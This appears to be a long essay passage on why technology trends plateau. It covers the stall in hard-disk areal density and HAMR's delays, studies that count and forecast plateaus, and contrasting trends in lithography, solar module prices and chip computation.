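The rate for the last period is an average, and growth was uneven within it. Density roughly doubled between 2010, when laptop drives had reached about 540 Gb/in², and 2015, then almost stopped growing. *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* (Gardner, 2022) lists the figures that manufacturers published for their products: 1,116 Gb/in² in 2015, 1,307 in 2017 and 1,146 for a leading drive of 2021. The drives differ in size and manufacturers do not all calculate density in the same way, but density clearly grew little, if at all, in those six years. Manufacturers also stopped advertising density, which Tom's Hardware compared to processor makers no longer advertising clock frequency.

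The slowdown started in 2010 (DSHR, 2016, *the medium term prospects for long term*), before floods in Thailand closed disk factories in late 2011 and pushed up prices. Because of the floods, some buyers took the slowdown for a temporary shortage. By 2014, well after the factories had recovered, storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the earlier trend.

### Kryder's law and the forecast for 2020

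The earlier trend is known as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, but published figures for its rate differ. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) gives a doubling time of about 12 months, and *SMR and HAMR Advancing HDD Areal Density* (Khan, 2025) gives 18. Both rates are closer to the fast growth of the 1990s than to the long-run average of 40 percent a year, at which density doubles in about 25 months.

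Kryder himself used the long-run rate. In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim compared hard disks with 13 newer kinds of memory to find out whether any could be cheaper by 2020. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news article about the study, reports their projection that if the current pace continued, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold more than 14 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40. The Register (2014) gives the capacity as 40 TB, but 14 TB is probably right, because typical drive capacity, 500 gigabytes in 2009, would reach about 14 TB after ten years of growth at 40 percent a year.

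In 2020 a drive with two such disks held 2 TB, a seventh of the forecast. The projected price works out at less than $3 per terabyte, while McKenzie put the actual price that year at just under $20. Kryder and Kim correctly predicted that disks would still be cheaper per terabyte than any rival. But they misjudged flash memory, which they expected to stop shrinking before 2020, because flash makers got around that limit by stacking memory cells in layers.

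The study examined the obstacles facing each rival technology but assumed that disk density would keep growing. That growth depended on a successor to perpendicular recording, and the industry had not yet managed to manufacture one.

### Perpendicular recording arrived on time

Until 2005, the grains in commercial drives were magnetized along the surface of the disk. In perpendicular recording, they are magnetized up or down through the film. The grains can then be tall columns, so engineers can make them narrower without losing as much volume. According to NPTEL's *Trilemma in magnetic recording*, a soft magnetic layer under the film also lets the head produce about twice the field. Doubling the field halves the minimum grain volume, by the formula above.

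Researchers had tried perpendicular recording since the early years of magnetic recording. Thompson and Best remarked that enthusiasts had spent millions of dollars on it and produced mostly theses and papers. At the densities of 2000, it was no better than the existing method, and a company that paused to switch would have fallen behind rivals who were doubling density every 18 months. Manufacturers switched in 2005 and 2006, when the old method was nearing its limits, and density rose more than eightfold over the following decade. The argument from stacked S-curves predicts this kind of handover.

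### Three substitutes that added little

As perpendicular recording approached its own limit, makers had several candidates to extend or replace it.

Shingled recording reached consumers in 2013. A write head must be fairly wide to produce a strong field, but a read head can be narrower. A shingled drive therefore writes each track partly over the previous one, like shingles on a roof, and leaves a strip just wide enough to read. This raises density by a factor of 2.25 to 2.5 in a geometrical model described by Khan. Actual gains have been much smaller, about 10 to 20 percent according to StorageNewsletter (2026). Western Digital's latest drives show a larger gain, however, holding 40 TB with shingling and 30 TB without.

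Shingled drives overlap their tracks, so rewriting one track damages the next. To change 4 kilobytes of data, a drive may have to rewrite a band of 64 megabytes, or 16,000 times as much. Some early models paused for a second or two while they reorganized their data. Shingling suits large data centers, where engineers can adapt their software to write in long sequences, but it works poorly for ordinary use.

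Microwave assistance uses a tiny oscillator in the write head to make the magnetization of the grains wobble, so that a weaker field can switch them. Toshiba sells drives with such an oscillator, but mainly uses it to strengthen the head's own field. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* notes that the fuller version, in which microwaves help switch the grains, is no longer in Toshiba's plans. Toshiba's best conventional drive holds 28 TB on 11 disks, or about 2.5 TB per disk. In October 2026, Toshiba was still preparing its 30 TB class (Shilov, 2026, *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*).

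Patterned media would avoid the trilemma differently. Manufacturers would shape the film into separate magnetic islands, one per bit, so a bit would no longer need many grains and its island could be large enough to resist heat. Thompson and Best thought this could raise density tenfold, and later calculations cited in *Multi-level recording in dual-layer FePt-C granular film for heat-assisted magnetic recording* (2023) suggest a limit of about 10 Tb/in².

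No company has sold a patterned-media disk. A 2 TB disk would need about eight trillion magnetic islands on each side, and at 10 Tb/in² their centers would be 8 nanometers apart. Semiconductor Digest's *Patterned magnetic media* (2006) describes a proposal to make them by drawing a master pattern with an electron beam and stamping copies from it. Twenty years later, Trantham still says a low-cost manufacturing process "needs innovation".

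### HAMR and its delay

The minimum grain volume follows from using the same K for storing and for writing. HAMR lowers K only for writing. The disk has an iron-platinum film, whose K is so high that reversing a cold grain's magnetization takes a field of more than 3 tesla. A laser heats the spot to over 400 °C just before writing. Near this temperature, the film loses most of its magnetism and K falls steeply, so an ordinary head can set the magnetic direction. The disk's rotation then carries the spot away from the laser, and it cools in about a nanosecond, which fixes the new direction. At room temperature, an iron-platinum grain about 3.3 nanometers across can reach a ratio of 60, while Thompson and Best put the limit for earlier materials at around 10 nanometers.

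Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954, and Seagate began developing it for hard disks in the late 1990s. The table compares Seagate's expectations with what happened. The first date comes from a 2008 Seagate roadmap described by DSHR (2013), the second from AnandTech's *Hard Disk Drives with HAMR Technology Set to Arrive in 2018*, the third from Tom's Hardware, and the fourth from McKenzie.

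| Plan | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HAMR begins to replace perpendicular recording | About 2009 | Volume production began in early 2024 |
| First HAMR drives on the market | 2018 | Selected customers tested samples in 2022 |
| 20 TB HAMR drives in volume | 2020 | Volume production began four years later, at about 30 TB |
| 50 TB drives | 2026 | 44 TB in 2026, with 50 TB planned for 2028 |

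From about 2016, Seagate kept announcing that volume production would begin the following year. Doubt about the physics did not cause the delay, since Seagate had already demonstrated a density of more than 1 Tb/in² in the laboratory in 2012, about 30 percent higher than the best perpendicular drives.

Engineers spent the first part of the delay making the hot spot small enough. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much narrower than half its wavelength, or about 400 nanometers for these lasers, but the hot spot has to be less than 50 nanometers wide. The head therefore carries a metal antenna, called a near-field transducer, that concentrates the light a few nanometers above the disk. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) describes 15 years of work on these antennas, which by then had produced several designs that could heat a small enough spot to 500 °C.

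Seagate spent much of the next decade making the parts last and producing them in quantity. The antenna has to survive for years next to the heat it creates, and the film has to withstand repeated heating. A drive with ten disks has 20 heads, each with its own antenna, so if each antenna had a 99 percent chance of lasting five years, about 18 percent of drives would lose at least one in that time. Tom's Hardware also names low manufacturing yield as a cause of delay.

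HAMR required almost every important component of the drive to change at once. The disks have to be glass, because aluminum may deform under the heat, and only one company, Hoya of Japan, makes the glass blanks. The drives also need a new film, a laser in every head and changes to the remaining parts. Customers then tested them for many months before trusting them with their data. Perpendicular recording had required far fewer changes. HAMR resembles the lithography tools that had to wait for new masks and resists, and its delay produced the kind of plateau that occurs when a successor technology arrives late.

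### More disks in each drive

While density stalled, manufacturers kept increasing drive capacity. The biggest drives held 10 TB in 2016 and 20 TB in 2021. Much of the gain came from filling drives with helium, which is lighter than air and so causes less drag and turbulence. This allows thinner disks to spin closer together, so more of them fit in a drive. The 10 TB drives had seven disks and the 20 TB drives had up to ten.

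Three extra disks account for a factor of about 1.4 in capacity, so each disk must also have held about 1.4 times as much. Part of that gain came from makers enlarging the disks slightly, and the rest came from higher density. These 3.5-inch drives were catching up with the density laptop drives had reached by 2015.

Adding disks is a weak replacement for increasing density. Each new disk needs two more heads, so the cost of the drive rises with its capacity, and the drive still has to fit into the same slot. Western Digital has reached 11 disks and plans for 14. Going from seven disks to 14 doubles capacity once, whereas density growth of 40 percent a year used to double it about every two years.

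### The rise of flash and the shrinking industry

Flash memory, which stores data in chips without moving parts, replaced hard disks where people would pay for speed. A flash drive finds data in microseconds, while a hard disk takes milliseconds to move its head and wait for the right part of the disk to come around. Around 2005, a *Scientific American* article predicted that small hard disks would replace flash in phones and cameras. Instead, flash replaced small disks in those devices, and then replaced disks in most laptops too. Gardner's editor notes that no new 2.5-inch disk drives had appeared since 2018.

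Makers shipped about 650 million hard disks in 2010 and 125 million in the year to March 2025. Flash drives now also hold more than hard disks, up to 122 TB. Disks still cost less per terabyte, which matters most to the operators of large data centers. Mellor (2026) reports in *Seagate HAMRing customers* that data-center drives made up 89 percent of the capacity Seagate shipped in the quarter that ended in mid-2026.

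The number of hard-disk makers fell as the market shrank. More than 220 companies have made hard disks since 1956, but about a dozen were left in the mid-1990s. Mergers in 2011 and 2012 reduced the number from five to three: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba.

Less competition might have slowed progress. Thompson and Best suspected that density grew unusually fast in the 1990s because IBM had chosen to compete through technology, and IBM left the business a few years later. But the slowdown began in 2010, before companies announced the first of the later mergers in March 2011.

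Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation*, examined what happened after the mergers by comparing disk makers with flash makers on research spending, patents, new products and price per gigabyte from 2007 to 2016. At Seagate all four measures improved. The results for Western Digital were mixed, perhaps because China's competition authority made it run the business it bought as a separate company until 2015. The study could not measure density because its product data came from Amazon listings that gave only capacity. It does not claim that the mergers caused the changes.

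Igami and Uetake built an economic model of the industry from 1996 to 2015. The incentive to innovate in their model rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to three, and beyond three it may rise a little further, stay flat or fall. This suggests that going from five firms to three did limited harm. However, they assumed that Kryder's law continues whatever the firms do, so the model cannot show whether consolidation slowed density growth.

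The evidence linking consolidation to the stall is therefore weak. Three firms may have felt less pressure than a dozen would have. Western Digital has said it prefers to wait until HAMR's extra capacity justifies its cost and risk, which it expects at 40 TB and above. But Seagate spent years trying to bring HAMR to market and missed its own target dates, which is hard to explain by a lack of competition.

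### Density in 2025 and 2026

Seagate's largest drive in 2025 held 36 TB on ten disks. In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced that it was shipping 44 TB drives in volume to two large cloud companies. These drives use shingling, which raises the capacity of each disk from 4 TB to 4.4 TB, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*.

The table follows Seagate's conventional drives. The densities are estimates, scaled from the 1,146 Gb/in² that Seagate published for its 2 TB disks.

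| Year | Capacity per disk (TB) | Estimated density (Tb/in²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 2028 (planned) | 5 | 2.9 |
| 2032 (planned) | 10 | 5.7 |

Laboratory results are well ahead of products. El Batal and Prohofsky (2025), in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution*, reported a demonstration of 6.5 TB per disk and said demonstrations take about five years to become products. By March 2026, Trantham could show 7 TB per disk, or about 4 Tb/in².

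The density of Seagate's hard disks has grown by about 15 percent a year since 2021. That is too fast to count as a stall, but well under half the old rate. The company's plans imply growth of 12 percent a year until 2028 and about 17 percent a year on average until 2032, though Seagate has a long record of missing its target dates. An industry research group projects about 20 percent a year.

HAMR also has yet to spread through the industry. It made up 40 percent of Seagate's data-center shipments in mid-2026, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). Western Digital plans to ship its first HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027 (鲍, *西部数据电话会*). Meanwhile, Western Digital has improved perpendicular recording further than many expected. Its 30 TB drive stores 2.7 TB on each of 11 disks, or roughly 1.6 Tb/in², which is about a third above the 1.2 Tb/in² limit the Computer History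 Museum gave in 2023.

Buyers have not yet seen much benefit. Demand from AI data centers has outrun supply, and Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28 percent in the year to autumn 2026. In this case, the stall in density also slowed the fall in storage costs, because improvements to other parts of a disk drive could not cut those costs as fast as rising density once had.

If density had grown by 40 percent a year since 2015, it would have reached about 45 Tb/in² in 2026, some 20 times its actual level. HAMR's lateness explains only part of that gap. According to the 2014 roadmap, several terabits per square inch were feasible with HAMR, and about 10 if engineers combined it with patterned media. Even if both methods had been ready on time, growth at the old rate would have reached that higher figure less than seven years after 2015.

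## How often technology trends plateau

Clock frequency, single-thread performance, airliner speed and disk density became well-known cases because they stalled, so they can't be used to estimate how often trends stall. Several groups of researchers have assembled broader collections of trends, but their results seem to conflict. Groups that tracked the best performance of bridges, lamps or printers found flat periods lasting years or decades, while those that tracked costs mostly found steady exponential decline.

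### Eighteen plateaus in eleven trends

AI Impacts examined 11 series of performance data, most covering at least 50 years. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The trends therefore spent about 45 percent of the time on a plateau, and a new plateau began for about every 26 years of progress. Eight of the plateaus lasted 20 years or more, or one for every 58 years of progress.

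| Trend | Years covered | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933–1938, 1943–1948, 1960–1970 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937–1982 |
| Most intense artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943–1960, 1976–1995 |

The plateau in bridge spans began with the Golden Gate Bridge, whose main span of 1,280 meters was more than twice as long as the 1929 record. By 1981 the record had risen only to 1,410 meters, but in 1998 a Japanese bridge reached 1,991 meters. Trends can also plateau after fast growth. Lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then did not change for 19 years.

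AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking at the charts, without a statistical test or a minimum length. Four of the 18 plateaus lasted only five years, too short to count as stalls. Two, in the energy of particle accelerators, were periods of slower growth. But four plateaus had not ended when the data did, so the average length of 21 years is too low.

The choice of trends probably exaggerates how common plateaus are. Eight of the 11 series come from an earlier AI Impacts project that looked for sudden jumps in technology, and a jump stands out most after a flat stretch. Most of the series also track records, and a record stays flat if nobody tries to break it. The survey counts the altitude record for human flight as flat from 1970 to 2023 because no crew traveled farther from Earth than Apollo 13. That plateau reflects where governments chose to send people more than what engineers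 could build.

### Long waits between steps

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis chose their technologies more systematically. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), they tested whether performance follows an S-curve in 14 technologies from four markets. In most of them, it did not. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and went flat again.

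In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 36 technologies from seven markets. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs count as three technologies, while a new filament counts as an improvement to an existing one. Gas-discharge lamps, the group that includes fluorescent tubes, made no progress for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years, they improved enough to retake the lead.

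After the first ten of those years, an observer might have concluded that gas-discharge lamps had reached their performance ceiling. A ceiling is hard to recognize from performance data alone, because a flat stretch looks the same whether it is the top of an S-curve or a pause before the next improvement.

### A five-year forecasting test

If technologies improve in steps, extending an exponential trend should often give poor forecasts. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested this on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Each of their 804 data points was the best performance that any product on sale achieved with a given technology in a given year. They held back the last five years of data for each technology, fitted several models to the earlier data, and compared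 the forecasts with what happened. One forecast assumed that performance would stay at its last known level.

They measured errors in natural logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true value counts the same as a forecast of half the true value. If a lamp produces 100 lumens per watt and the forecast was 157, the error is ln(157/100), or 0.45. They averaged the yearly errors for each technology and took the median across technologies.

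| Forecast | Median error (natural log) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Predicting no change was more accurate than both the exponential model and the S-curves. Only Sood and colleagues' own step-and-wait model did better. It estimates how long a technology will stay flat and how large its next step will be. By its estimates, incandescent lamps improved by about 12 percent every 20 years, and magnetic storage by about 42 percent every 15 months. When the models also used information such as a technology's age and number of competitors, the exponential model's error fell to 0.30, which was still worse than predicting no change, and the step-and-wait model's error fell to 0.13.

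At least five of the 25 technologies did not improve during the test period. They included optical discs and copper cables, for which the step-and-wait model correctly forecast five flat years.

However, the median doesn't reflect the worst misses. LEDs improved so quickly that every model with the extra information underestimated them by a factor of three or more on average, and the step-and-wait model was too low by a factor of four. The mean error across the 25 technologies is 0.41 for the step-and-wait model and 0.42 for the exponential model. The step-and-wait model was better for the typical technology, but it had little or no advantage for someone who would lose most by missing a large jump.

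Five years is also a short test. For a technology that improves by about 8 percent a year, a no-change forecast would have an average error of 0.24 over five years, but after 20 years it would be too low by a factor of five. The data also record the best product on sale, so they stay flat between product launches even when engineers are making steady progress in the laboratory. Although the test is strong evidence against assuming smooth growth over a few years, it is weak evidence about decades.

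### Steady exponentials in cost

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a similar test on the cost of 62 technologies, ranging from beer to transistors. Their series covered between 10 and 39 years. They went through the past year by year, using only the data available up to that point to forecast the rest of each series. They compared six formulas, of which two are the best known:

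Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × Q^(−w)

Here t is time, Q is cumulative production (the total number of units made so far), and A, B, m and w are constants for each technology. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

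Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good because production grew exponentially in almost every case. If production Q grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost also falls exponentially over time, at the rate w × g. Their forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing exponentially, but the data contained too few such cases to tell the two laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount. Switching between them therefore gives forecasters little protection against an unexpected plateau.

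Forecast errors grew slowly with the forecasting horizon. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year from roughly 0.17. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

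Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar dataset to work out how large such errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount, plus a random shock of typical size K. The shocks do not cancel out, because each year's change starts from wherever the previous year left off. For a forecast τ years ahead based on the five most recent yearly changes, the expected squared error is

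2K² × (τ + τ²/5)

The first term comes from new shocks adding up. The second comes from misjudging the average rate of change, and it dominates at long horizons because a small mistake in a trend's slope adds to the forecast error every year.

Farmer and Lafond checked the model against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adjusted for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. For a technology as variable as solar panels, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 5 if it is based on five yearly changes, and about 2 if it is based on 33.

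Some of the 53 trends changed direction or speed abruptly, but Farmer and Lafond found that these breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Flattening in some trends could explain this, but few of the series were long enough for a proper test.

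Their model also explains why counting plateaus by eye is unreliable. Solar panel costs fell by an average of about 10 percent a year, with K at 0.15. In the adjusted model, a technology with those figures has about a one-in-eight chance of ending any given five-year period no cheaper than it began, even if its long-run trend never changes. Some short plateaus in other data may also be noise.

The two sets of forecasting tests conflict less than they seem to. Nagy and colleagues did not include a forecast of no change among the six formulas they compared. The median technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample got about 7 percent cheaper each year, so its cost halved in ten years. A forecast of no change would therefore be off by a factor of 2, compared with about 1.5 for a typical exponential forecast. Over a decade, exponential extrapolation is modestly more accurate for most technologies and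 much more accurate for the few that improve as fast as computer chips.

### Which trends enter the databases

Researchers can study only the trends for which somebody kept data, and they exclude some of those when they clean the data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline and gas pipelines. In the United States, the cost of nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold, while solar panels, which came into use at about the same time, became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Dropping the 13 makes sense in a study of how predictable improvement is, but the remaining 53 cannot show how often technologies fail to improve.

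Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53. Many of the chemical series end at the same time because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, the year before the first oil crisis. Oil was the chemical industry's main raw material and an important source of its energy, so longer series might well have contained more reversals.

Nagy and colleagues' database includes only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. That excludes substitutes that never reached the market, such as patterned disks, and products built only briefly, such as Concorde. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell by much in their sample. But production often falls when customers lose interest in a technology, and Wright's law predicts that costs will then stop improving.

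Studies of performance have the same problem. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count just over 30 areas of technology with reliable measurements of the rate of improvement, and these account for less than 15 percent of US patents. Measuring a rate requires comparable data over a long period, which people have rarely collected for software or clinical medicine. People have more reason to keep such records when a technology is improving quickly.

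A database can also miss a plateau if its data end too soon. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. The amount of DRAM a dollar could buy grew almost perfectly exponentially for many years and then slowed. Anyone who had stopped collecting data before the slowdown would have counted DRAM among the steadiest trends.

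### How good a fit can hide a plateau

Although other studies found irregular progress, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found that an exponential trend fitted the data well in all 28 areas of technology it examined. One criterion was r², the share of the variation in the data that a straight line on a logarithmic chart accounts for. The paper treated values above 0.7 as good and also tested for statistical significance.

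A high r² does not rule out a long plateau. Suppose a metric grows at a constant exponential rate for 30 years and then stays flat for ten. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 41 yearly values still has an r² of 0.96. If the metric grows for 20 years and then stays flat for another 20, r² is 0.80, which is still above the threshold. In both cases r² stays high because most of the variation comes from the difference between the early and late values, even though the metric is no longer growing at the end of the series.

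Magee and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that performance rises roughly exponentially over the whole length of a series. It does not show that growth was steady within each decade, so it is compatible with the plateaus found by AI Impacts and by Sood and Tellis.

### Cost, performance and the choice of field

A stall in performance may appear in a cost series only as a slowdown. If disk drive capacity rises 20 percent a year and the price of a drive falls 5 percent, a gigabyte gets about 21 percent cheaper each year. If capacity then stops rising, a gigabyte still gets 5 percent cheaper each year, and the change is easy to overlook in noisy data.

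Costs can also rise while a technology gets better. Farmer and Lafond point out that making power plants cleaner and safer costs money, but a series in dollars per kilowatt-hour records only the higher price. Their data on television sets track the cost of one set and leave out the large improvement in quality. A cost series may therefore show a plateau while performance is still improving, or miss progress that buyers would notice.

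The result depends even more on how broadly researchers define a technology. An ordinary incandescent bulb produces about 15 lumens per watt, much as it did a century ago. Fluorescent tubes improved to about 100 and then leveled off, and the best LED lamps now exceed 200. Sood and Tellis would count these as three technologies, two of them on a plateau. Someone who plotted the most efficient lamp of any kind would see efficiency rise more than tenfold, as expected from stacked S-curves.

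Magee and colleagues conclude that Moore's law describes long-term change better when the data come from many designs, while Wright's law may be more relevant to a single design made in one factory. To use Wright's law, forecasters must decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, examines whether making one variant of a technology also lowers the cost of others. Suppose costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production, and two variants each have half the market. If making one does not lower the cost of the other, each is one doubling behind where it would be if all the production counted, so its cost is 25 percent higher.

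Over very long periods, progress across a whole field can speed up. In their 2011 study *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues found that the data on information technology were consistent with doubling times that kept getting shorter, as Kurzweil had argued for computing. They also asked whether such growth could continue.

Whole fields also plateau. The bridge record is open to any type of bridge and the light record to any light source, yet both barely moved for decades. The stalls in clock frequency and airliner speed were similarly broad, affecting every manufacturer and every design in ordinary use. The stall in disk density was narrower, affecting one technology while flash memory kept improving.

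## What separated the trends that bent from those that continued

The stalls in clock frequency, single-thread performance, airliner speed and disk density are easier to understand when compared with trends that continued. Three useful examples are the smallest feature that optical lithography can print, the price of solar modules, and the total computation a chip can do. Informed people wrongly predicted that each of these trends would end, which makes them good comparisons.

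### Optical lithography

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) traced 15 years of forecasts that light would soon be too coarse for printing circuits. As explained earlier, the smallest feature a tool can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA is the lens aperture. In about 1977, experts put the shortest practical wavelength at 240 nanometers, the largest practical aperture at 0.167 and k₁ at 1.0. These values gave a limit of 1,440 nanometers, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light.

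The figure of 0.167 depended on how chipmakers worked, though it looked like a fact about optics. A larger aperture reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp. This depth is 0.5 × λ / NA², and chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, λ / NA. That requires an NA of 0.167 at any wavelength. Chipmakers then learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and built much larger lenses than experts had thought possible, and better resists lowered k₁.

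The table compares the 1977 assumptions with the best research results of the early 1990s and with the most advanced tools that use 193-nanometer light. These tools have water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA above 1.

| | Forecast of about 1977 | Early 1990s | Best 193-nanometer tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (nanometers) | 240 | 240 | 193 |
| NA | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
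| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Smallest feature (nanometers) | 1,440 | 240 | 40 |

Features ended up 36 times finer than the predicted limit. Lenses contributed a factor of 8 and k₁ a factor of 3.6. Shorter wavelengths, which the forecasters had considered the only practical route, contributed a factor of 1.2.

Experts kept announcing new limits for optical lithography. When Henderson wrote, they put the limit at about 200 nanometers and expected the technology to reach its end in three or four years. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. SemiWiki, a trade blog, says that effort was based on the false assumption that optical lithography could not get below 250 nanometers. Resor describes a later industry roadmap that gave optical lithography six more years and was obsolete within four.

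Chipmakers eventually needed a successor for their finest patterns. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, entered volume production in about 2019, more than a decade later than planned. Until then, chipmakers used several exposures to print a single layer, which cost more but kept features shrinking.

### Solar modules

Solar modules are usually compared by price per watt of capacity in full sunlight. Farmer and Lafond put this price at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. By the end of 2025 it was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), or roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars. The price fell almost 30,000-fold in 69 years, an average of 14 percent a year.

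Forecasters mostly expected the price of clean energy technology to fall less than it did. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy models overestimated the cost of switching to clean energy because they underestimated how quickly renewables would improve. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. In 2021 the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80 percent price fall in ten years. He also warned that prices might stop falling, because a shortage of purified silicon had just pushed them up. The price of solar modules fell by about 90 percent between 2013 and 2025.

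Even extending the past trend gave too high a price. Farmer and Lafond's model, fitted to prices up to 2013, gives a middle forecast for 2025 of about 25 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from 5 cents to $1.20. The actual price was near the bottom of that range. But part of the recent fall came from manufacturers building too many factories and then cutting prices sharply in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the price rose by about a cent.

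Most of the decline in solar module prices came from many smaller savings, such as thinner wafers, less silver and bigger factories, and did not require a radically new method. Crystalline silicon still makes up about 98 percent of module manufacturing capacity, and thin-film modules, once a promising rival, make up about 2 percent. A silicon cell design called TOPCon overtook the older PERC design in 2024, but it produces only 8 percent more power from the same area. TOPCon modules convert 23.5 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with 21.7 percent for PERC.

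PV Tech reports that the price of solar modules fell 26 percent with each doubling of cumulative production between 1976 and 2025, while Our World in Data gives 20 percent. Under Wright's law, prices keep falling at the same yearly rate only while production grows exponentially. Shipments did not grow between 2024 and 2025. If shipments stay flat, each doubling of cumulative production will take twice as long as the one before, and prices will fall more slowly.

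### Total computation per chip

While clock frequency stalled, the number of calculations a chip could do per second kept rising. The research group Epoch AI finds that the performance of chips used for machine learning has grown by 36 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic. In its data, Nvidia's GTX 280 of 2008 could do 0.62 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 can do 80 trillion. That is a 129-fold increase in 17 years, or 33 percent a year. Most of the increase came from raising the number of arithmetic units from 240 to 20,480, since the clock became only about 1.5 times as fast.

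This growth also continued despite a prediction that it would end. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected that multicore chips would become only 3.7 to 7.9 times faster in the decade from 2008, but the peak performance of Nvidia's chips rose 26-fold by 2018. The comparison favors Nvidia, because peak performance measures what a chip could do with every unit busy, while the projection was for the speed of actual programs.

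Nvidia also adapted its chips to neural networks. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at low precision, as these networks require. Between 2022 and 2025, the 32-bit performance of its leading AI chips rose by about 20 percent, while their 16-bit performance with tensor cores rose 2.5-fold.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is counted as one chip, but it consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package and draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100 of 2022. Per watt, or per piece of silicon, its 16-bit performance is only about 26 percent higher than the H100's, a gain of 8 percent a year. Most of the recent growth in this measure therefore came from bigger packages that use more power, and there is a limit to the size and power use that buyers will accept.

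### Six features compared

The table rates all seven trends on six features that might explain why some stalled. The ratings are judgments based on the histories above and in earlier sections. "Steep" means that buyers or manufacturers would have needed much more than twice as much money, power or fuel to double the metric with the existing method.

| Trend | Cost of the next gain | Substitute competitive when needed | Buyers would pay for more | Another metric could serve buyers | Research funding kept growing | Rules blocked the substitute |
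|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalled or slowed** | | | | | | |
| Clock frequency | Steep | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Single-thread performance | Steep | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Airliner speed | Steep | No | Few would | Yes | Not for supersonic airliners | Partly |
| Disk density | Steep | Not until 2024 | Yes | Partly | Probably | No |
| **Continued** | | | | | | |
| Optical lithography | Steep, but offset | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
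| Solar module price | Gentle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Computation per chip | Gentle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

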